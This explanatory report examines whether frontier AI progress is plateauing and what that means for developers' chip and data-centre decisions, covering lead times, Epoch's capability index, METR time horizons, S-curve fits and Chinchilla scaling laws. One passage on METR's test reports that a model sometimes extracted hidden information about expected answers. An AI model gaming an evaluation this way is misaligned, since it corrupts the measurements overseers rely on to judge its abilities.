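# Will frontier AI progress plateau, and how does the answer shape developers' hardware choices?

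## What would a plateau be, and why must hardware buyers guess about it in advance?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them. Both require specialised computer chips, which the companies buy or rent in very large numbers and house in data centres. The industry calls the most capable models at any time the frontier, and these models have improved quickly for several years. Whether they will keep improving matters a great deal to anyone ordering hardware, because chips and data centres take years to design and build. Buyers have to commit before they know how good the next models will be or what customers will pay for them.

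### Models, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how they connect, and what each does with the numbers it receives. Most leading models use some version of the transformer architecture. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the transformer's characteristic part is an "attention" mechanism, which helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Two models can share an architecture and differ in every weight, which matters a lot when someone proposes to build a model into a chip.

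Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Further training refines the result, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.

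Inference is the running of the finished model. The chips use the model's fixed weights to turn an input into an output. Every question that a customer types into a chatbot requires inference, and so do the developer's own tests and experiments. Each question used to take little computing power, or compute for short. "Reasoning" models use more because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes compute.

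Developers use scaling laws to estimate how much extra training compute will improve a model. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute, data and number of weights used. As these inputs grow, the error falls fairly smoothly, but each equal gain takes a larger increase than the one before. For example, if one gain took ten times the original compute, the next gain of the same size might take a hundred times the original compute. These diminishing returns are not a plateau, because the model keeps improving as long as somebody pays for the next increase. Bengio and colleagues put the compute cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026, and expected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

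A smooth fall in error also doesn't mean a smooth rise in usefulness. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers, for example, once people prompted them to work step by step. Even a buyer who fully trusts the scaling law has to guess which new abilities the next increase in scale will bring.

### From general chips to narrow ones

AI chips range from ones that can do almost any large parallel calculation to ones that can do a single thing:

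- A GPU, or graphics processing unit, began as a chip for drawing images, and its programmable design lets it train and run nearly any model; Nvidia is the leading maker.
- A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's own chip for the arithmetic of neural networks. The first version handled inference only, as *Google AI Chief Jeff Dean's ML System Architecture Blueprint* (2018) recounts, and later ones also train models.
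- An inference chip mainly runs models, though it may run many different ones. OpenAI (2026) describes its Jalapeño chip, which it developed with the chipmaker Broadcom, as flexible enough for all large language models.
- A model-specific chip has one model's weights or architecture built permanently into its circuits.

A designer who knows exactly what a chip will compute can leave out everything else and use the saved space and energy to do that one job faster or more cheaply. But the chip then has fewer other uses if the job changes.

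### Four things people call a plateau

The word "plateau" covers several developments that need not arrive together.

- A capability plateau is a lasting stop or sharp slowdown in what the best models can do.
- A compute slowdown is a fall in the growth rate of the compute available to frontier developers.
- Architecture settling means that new models keep the same blueprint for years, whether or not they keep improving.
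- A revenue plateau means that income from AI stops growing, whatever happens to capability.

Suppose a developer keeps the same model architecture from 2027 to 2031. Every four months it releases a clearly more capable model, with new weights trained on better data and with longer reinforcement learning. A chip with the architecture built into its circuits and the weights stored in ordinary memory could run all of the dozen or so models, but one with the first model's weights built into its circuits would be out of date in four months. Suppose also that by 2029 most customers find the cheaper, older models good enough and stop paying for better ones. The developer's revenue would then level off even though its models were still improving.

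Capability might plateau while engineers keep changing the architecture to deliver the same quality for less money. A chip hard-wired for the old architecture would then become obsolete. So expecting models to stop improving is not, by itself, a reason to choose specialised chips.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses passenger aircraft as the historical parallel for "Progress stalls", one of four scenarios for 2030 that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Airliners got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. But passenger numbers kept growing for decades, so an airline that stopped buying aircraft in 1960 because speeds had peaked would have made a serious mistake.

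Over a longer period the four do affect one another. Bengio and colleagues note that if investment in AI fails to produce revenue, companies may cut their spending on scale. Compute would then grow more slowly, and more of the gains would have to come from better algorithms. A compute slowdown could take a while to show in the models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a developer whose total compute is growing more slowly can still enlarge its training runs at the old pace for another year or two, by giving training a larger share of its compute.

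### How far ahead the buyer has to see

In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, said that a chip design started today might take two years to reach a data centre, and the chip then has to stay useful for another three to five. Its designers therefore try to predict what calculations people will want to run two to six years ahead. Small changes can sometimes go into the next generation of Google's TPU chips, Dean said, but bigger ones generally have to wait for the one after it. Google also includes some speculative features that take up little of the chip's area, so a wrong guess wastes little space.

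OpenAI has gone faster, at least on one part of the work. It took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, and OpenAI believes that no high-performance chip of this kind has had a shorter development cycle. It gives part of the credit to its own AI models, which sped up some of the design work. But tape-out is some way short of a working data centre. OpenAI unveiled the chip in June 2026 and planned the first deployment for the end of that year. The partnership is older still: when the two companies announced their agreement in October 2025, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips* reported that they had already been working together for more than 18 months. From there to first deployment is over two and a half years, although some of that was presumably preliminary talk. The commitment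 also runs well past the first chip, with OpenAI (2025) planning for 10 gigawatts of custom hardware by the end of 2029. (Data-centre builders measure size by electrical power. One gigawatt would supply about a million American homes.)

With hardware that already exists, the wait depends on the size of the order. Epoch AI made these estimates in 2025:

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
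|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, though it says the effect could be much smaller. If that is right, guessing gets harder as the industry grows, because developers placing bigger orders have to predict further ahead. Longer waits are also one reason to expect growth in compute to slow, even if nothing goes wrong with the models.

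Build times vary widely between sites. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas takes about two years and $32 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In an exceptional case, the AI company xAI reportedly finished its Colossus 1 site in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Gigawatt-scale sites go from construction to operation in just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). According to Epoch AI's overview *AI data centers* (updated November 2026), the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

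Those figures probably understate how early the buyer must decide. Epoch AI measures from the start of land clearing or construction, by which time the developer has already chosen the site and made many of its plans. It measures to first operation, which it dates to the first sign of live electrical load. That may come long before the whole campus is running.

Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts construction of the shell at 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but cites a national average of four years between asking a utility for power and getting it, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The largest sites open in under two years, some of them by bringing their own supply. Abilene, for instance, starts on gas generators at the site and connects to the grid later.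 These short build times come from well-funded projects that avoided the wait for a grid connection, so other buyers should not count on them. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction, even though new capacity had reached a record in 2025. In June, Blunt's *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* (2026) found that delays had grown in recent months.

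Buyers who reserve space in somebody else's data centre must still guess in advance. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, and that he is more sure of what models will be able to do than of when the revenue will follow.

The sums at stake are large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A buyer who plans to use standard GPUs can, in principle, delay part of the hardware spending until construction is well along, but one who wants a custom chip has to start designing it at about the same time as the building, or earlier.

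Finally, buyers must estimate how long the chips will stay useful, and people disagree about this. The limit is mostly economic, because a working chip stops being worth its electricity and floor space once newer ones do the job much more cheaply. Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from five years to six at the start of 2024. A year later it cut the figure back to five for some of them because technology was moving faster, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that even five years is too generous and that one to three is realistic.

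The main counter-argument is that a chip can train frontier models for a year or two, then run inference, and finally do bulk computing for buyers who do not need the latest hardware. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* accepts this logic in principle and says that, if it holds, a lifespan of five or six years might be justified. Analysts at Alpine Macro, cited in Fortune (2025), added that better software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. These arguments do not settle how long a chip will stay useful, partly because that depends on whether AI progress plateaus. If models stop growing, old chips may stay adequate for longer, but a run of much larger models could leave them short of memory, so a buyer's estimate of a chip's life includes a guess about AI progress.

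### Three decisions

Developers first decide how much hardware to order. That depends mostly on future revenue, since customers' payments eventually have to cover the bill. Capability matters only to the extent that better models bring in more money.

The developer must also divide its hardware between training and inference. Training deserves a large share if another round will produce a much better model, but if the improvement will be very small, the chips earn more by serving customers. GPUs let the developer postpone this choice and even reverse it. The GPUs at Colossus 1 originally trained models, but by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to take over the whole site, with more than 220,000 GPUs, to serve its own subscribers. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) treats the deal as evidence of the value of that flexibility.

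Buyers must also decide how specialised their hardware should be. Buying an inference chip is a bet that demand for running models will last, and the chip loses much of its value if the developer later needs the capacity for training. Building a model architecture into the circuits adds a bet that the architecture will stop changing much. If the weights are built in as well, customers must still want that exact model after the chip has been designed, manufactured and installed, and for long enough afterwards to recover its cost.

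## Has frontier progress slowed so far?

A developer considering a bet on a capability plateau would want to know whether one has already begun. In late 2024 many people thought it had, and they had some evidence.

### The "wall" of late 2024

Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, using larger networks, more data and more compute. Then employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters anonymously that this method was no longer delivering what they had hoped. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarized the reports. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model was also disappointing, and Anthropic's largest planned model, Claude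 3.5 Opus, was behind schedule. One clear cause was that developers were struggling to find good text they had not already taken from the web. When OpenAI pretrained Orion on AI-generated data, the model turned out too similar to its predecessors.

Critics felt vindicated. In *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report carried at the time by Hürriyet Daily News, Gary Marcus dismissed as a fantasy the idea that continued scaling would give language models human-level general intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall" on 14 November without elaborating. Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off and, judging by eye from the rate of improvement, thought human-level AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027. But he also said that progress could stop at any time, and that he wondered about this whenever his company trained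 a new model.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many tests into one score, it reached 137.6, about 9 points above GPT-4o from May 2024 and slightly above the trend for models of its type. But OpenAI had already achieved a higher score by training GPT-4o to reason at length before answering. The resulting model, o1, scored 142.7 in December 2024. So the anonymous employees were probably right that a bigger pretraining run no longer improved models as much as it used to. People who concluded that the models would stop improving were wrong, because developers had found something else to scale.

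### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, only works for models of roughly the right ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI gets round this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is then

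score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can therefore appear on the same scale without being tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' scores link the benchmarks.

ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), combining so many benchmarks has the drawback that an ECI point does not correspond to anything outside the index.

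Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to the scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models that held the top score when they came out. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They rose by 6 points a year across the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5. The faster rate has lasted for most of two years, so it was not just a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for the same speedup in four measures, including a composite of mathematics tests, and found it in the ECI and some of the others.

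The trend is less clear over short periods. A typical score has a 90% confidence interval of two or three points either side, equivalent to a couple of months of progress. None of the models that Epoch lists between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5, while the trend line rose to 164.5, so someone could have argued that August that progress had plateaued.

New results in November contradicted the case for a slowdown. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to that week, stood at 168, and its 90% range for the next leading model ran from about 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line. On 17 November, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that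 OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. Two companies reaching the same level makes a fluke less likely, but it does not establish a faster trend.

The newest disagreement is about whether progress has sped up. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, have recently improved faster than their old trend, but the ECI has not clearly done so. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that the research nonprofit METR published on 5 December to explain the gap. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, so better text prediction may not raise every model's test scores equally.

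### How METR measures progress

METR also produces the best-known alternative to the ECI. It records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. For example, a model would have a two-hour horizon if it nearly always finished tasks that take a person ten minutes, finished half of those that take two hours, and rarely finished those that take two days.

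The figure measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

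The calculation resembles Epoch's. In a version that Nguyen and Fithian use as their baseline, a model's chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α is the model's ability and β, the same for every model, says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Each time α rises by β, the horizon doubles. A steady rise in ability therefore produces an exponential rise in task length, which is why Epoch's straight line and METR's steep curve can describe the same progress. Anyone who finds one chart reassuring and the other alarming is mostly reacting to the choice of scale.

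The horizons have grown enormously:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
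| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |

The first five figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. It estimates that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The figure for Opus 4.6 is from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this much too low.

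In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less robust, and counting failed human attempts, for instance, raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, so it matters little for whether progress has slowed.

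Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI models, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take thirty. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Models crossed this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so the very short recent doubling times may exaggerate the speed-up. But the gains since then have been harder to make than their multiples suggest. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

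### The S-curve argument

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth accelerates, passes an inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. The paper fits a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had led the field, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025. If that is right, growth had already begun to slow by the time the paper was published.

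METR rejects the logistic fit because it has seen no slowing and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. The table below compares a pure exponential with two S-curves that have ceilings of 4,000 and 1,000 minutes. All three horizons start at one minute and at first double every period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Ceiling of 4,000 minutes | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes |
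|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 241 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 815 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,024 | 804 |

After six doubling periods, the curves differ by at most 6%. After eight, they differ by about 20%, which is still far less than the uncertainty in METR's figure for any recent model. But after twelve, the curve without a ceiling has reached 4,096 minutes, while the other is near 800. Very small changes in the early data can therefore change the estimated ceiling a lot. For the same reason, smooth past growth doesn't prove that there is no ceiling nearby.

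The simple curve implies a ceiling, though, and METR has since measured later models above it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here falls in early June 2025. In METR's data at the time, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the curve was at around 100 minutes in early June. That implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the sample, and METR measured it at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. The interval around that estimate included the ceiling, so the result alone did not rule out the curve. Three months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about five hours.

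The close fit to the old data was also less impressive than it looked. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they measured the errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a curve that predicts fifty seconds for a five-second horizon is off by only 45 seconds, despite being wrong by a factor of ten, while one that misses a three-hour horizon by 10% is off by 18 minutes. Their method therefore favours whichever curve best fits the last few models. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on data used to fit them.

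Ge and colleagues also proposed a second forecast, which the early 2026 results do not refute. They model capability as the product of a base model and its reasoning skills, each following its own S-curve. In their model, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Because the two are multiplied, growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other, and total capability looks exponential until the last component flattens. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off. Whether capability actually levels off depends on whether there is another advance as large as reasoning, a question Ge and colleagues do not try to answer.

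This argument is better than the simple curve, and it fits the history of the "wall" fairly well. It is also easier to defend against contrary evidence, since a supporter can explain any continued growth by adding another component. The argument later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the February paper had called continued exponential growth plausible and presented the argument as an alternative.

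The evidence since July 2026 is against a plateau, but little of it can come from METR's original test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measuring the models is becoming harder. Their newer evaluations include tasks far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The November ECI scores also came after the date when the forecasts diverge.

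### When the test runs out

The last two rows of METR's table show no increase in time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is five months newer, had one of 11.3 hours. This is more likely because METR's old tasks had become too easy to separate the two models than because progress had slowed. GPT-5.6 Sol scores six points higher on the ECI, which is about the usual gain over five months.

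METR warned in May that its test was unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. With so few hard tasks, one more success or failure can shift the result by hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's result also depends on how cheating is scored, because the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answers. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, but counting them as successes would raise the horizon above 270 hours.

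Percentage scores hide progress in a more predictable way. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test and each new version improves by the same amount in underlying ability, enough to add 2 to the exponent in Epoch's formula. The scores rise to 28%, 74%, 96% and 99%. The second upgrade adds 46 points and the fourth adds fewer than 4, even though ability improves equally in both. A chart of this benchmark would show a burst of progress followed by a stall.

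Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, followed a similar path. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Even a much better model could now score at most 2.4 points higher.

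Progress was faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Only the standard set-up therefore leaves room to measure further progress. The gap between Astra's two scores also shows that some of what passes for a model's ability depends on the software around it.

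The ECI avoids this as long as somebody keeps adding harder benchmarks. If those ran short, its newest scores would depend on a few remaining problems, as METR's did by mid-2026.

### The case that progress is weaker than it looks

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts for an assessment every five years. The November 2026 report says that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now reaching its limits, because new high-quality data are scarce and compute for frontier models costs too much. The 12 panellists expect the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

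The panel made this forecast about the method and did not say that capability has stopped rising. Its diagnosis is close to one that circulated in late 2024, when data really was scarce but models still improved. Giving models more time to reason also requires chips, so hardware buyers still have to pay for them, but for inference rather than pretraining. Stanford HAI (2026), the same university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in its AI Index that capabilities were advancing quickly. The AI100 panel seems to have had the pace in mind too, since it warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

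A more damaging objection is that the tests measure the wrong thing. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check whether a model succeeded, which is the kind of problem where reinforcement learning works best. Much real work is different. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

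*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark charts with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The comparison uses models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they complete with 80% reliability. Horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

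Naam's gap is too large to blame on noise, and METR itself has found that the models it tests do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The gap matters more to a buyer than the exact ECI score, since customers pay for work they can use. But models can do poorly at real work and still be improving. Even Naam's figures show them improving, though more slowly than the benchmarks imply, and four months at one company is a short record for judging a trend.

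In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the company's code changes, even though AI now wrote most of its production code, which had led some people to expect a speed-up. The steady rise is evidence against both a runaway acceleration and a slowdown, and Epoch's straight line shows the same pattern on a similar index. DeepMind's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

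## Do scaling laws predict a plateau?

Benchmarks measure only existing models, so developers use scaling laws to predict how future ones will perform, and they have spent enormous sums on the basis of these predictions. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for better architectures. The discovery that size alone brought predictable gains led people such as Dario Amodei to the present strategy of building larger models. Sceptics use the same formulas to argue that this strategy will soon stop producing worthwhile gains.

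### The formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. When they divided the compute well between model size and training data, the results followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. A loss of 1.94, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.
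- C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One of these is what a machine doing 10^15 operations a second gets through in a day.
- C₀ is a constant from the fit, about 310 million petaflop/s-days.
- The exponent, 0.050, sets how quickly the loss falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89.

Taken literally, this formula has no plateau, since enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not happen, because nobody can be certain of the next word in most sentences. They guessed that the trend would level off at a loss of about 1.7, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but thought their numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

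Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They fitted it to more than 400 models, and people usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test their findings:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- E is the floor, 1.69 in their fit. Even a perfect predictor would have this much loss, because text is partly unpredictable.
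- N is the number of weights, also called parameters. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- D is the number of training tokens. The term B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as its predecessor Gopher, and used the same training compute on more than four times the text. It beat Gopher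 on a large range of tests and took much less compute to run.

### What it costs to halve the error

The 2020 formula has no floor, so all of the loss is reducible. To halve it, a developer must multiply compute by 2^20, or 1,048,576, because (2^20)^0.05 = 2. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, had this kind of figure in mind when he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that each halving of the remaining error takes "a million times as much compute".

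Halving the error takes much less compute under the Chinchilla law. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many weights, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Multiplying the two gives about 91 times the compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, also put the figure at roughly 90 times.

The two estimates differ so much partly because the million-fold increase halves the whole loss, including the floor it can never fall below, while the 91-fold increase halves only the part above the floor, the reducible error. Leaving the floor out of a fit also makes progress look slower than it is. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor, the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two. The 91-fold figure is therefore the better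 estimate for the reducible error.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026. At unchanged prices, a run 91 times as large would still cost about $46 billion, and one a million times as large would cost around $500 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

The table applies the Chinchilla law to the Chinchilla model itself and then halves the reducible error three times.

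| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 91 | 0.123 | 1.81 |
| 8,300 | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 760,000 | 0.031 | 1.72 |

Each 91-fold increase in compute halves the reducible error, and more compute never stops helping. The returns diminish because each halving removes half as much error as the one before and takes 91 times as much compute. A plot of the last column would therefore seem to plateau just above 1.69.

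The floor reflects how unpredictable the text is, so it is not a limit on ability either. A model that reached it would predict human writing as well as possible, but nobody knows what else it could do.

### How far the formulas can be trusted

Both laws were fitted to past pretraining runs and become less reliable the further they are extrapolated from those runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla form to small runs, used it to predict larger ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

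Researchers at Meta have published a revision. In the Chinchilla law, extra data helps a large model exactly as much as a small one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this isn't true, and that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Their formula adds one exponent, k:

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

With k = 1, the new formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. On Meta's own training runs, it cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's runs, that error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, although predictions closer to the fitted range improved a lot.

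At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, a 5% error is about 0.1, which is 40% of the loss that scaling could still remove. The larger runs in Meta's set also used only about 10^22 operations each, a small fraction of what a frontier run uses. At very large scales, the formula stops being much use. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), the floor, which scaling can't remove, eventually makes up almost all of the predicted loss, so every way of dividing the compute looks equally good.

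### Small errors and long tasks

Customers pay for finished work, and loss is a poor guide to that. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a simple model of a long task. Suppose that an AI gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins everything. The chance of finishing t steps is then p^t, and the longest task it can finish with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a task of 100 steps, this gives:

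| Errors per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7% | 17 |
| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

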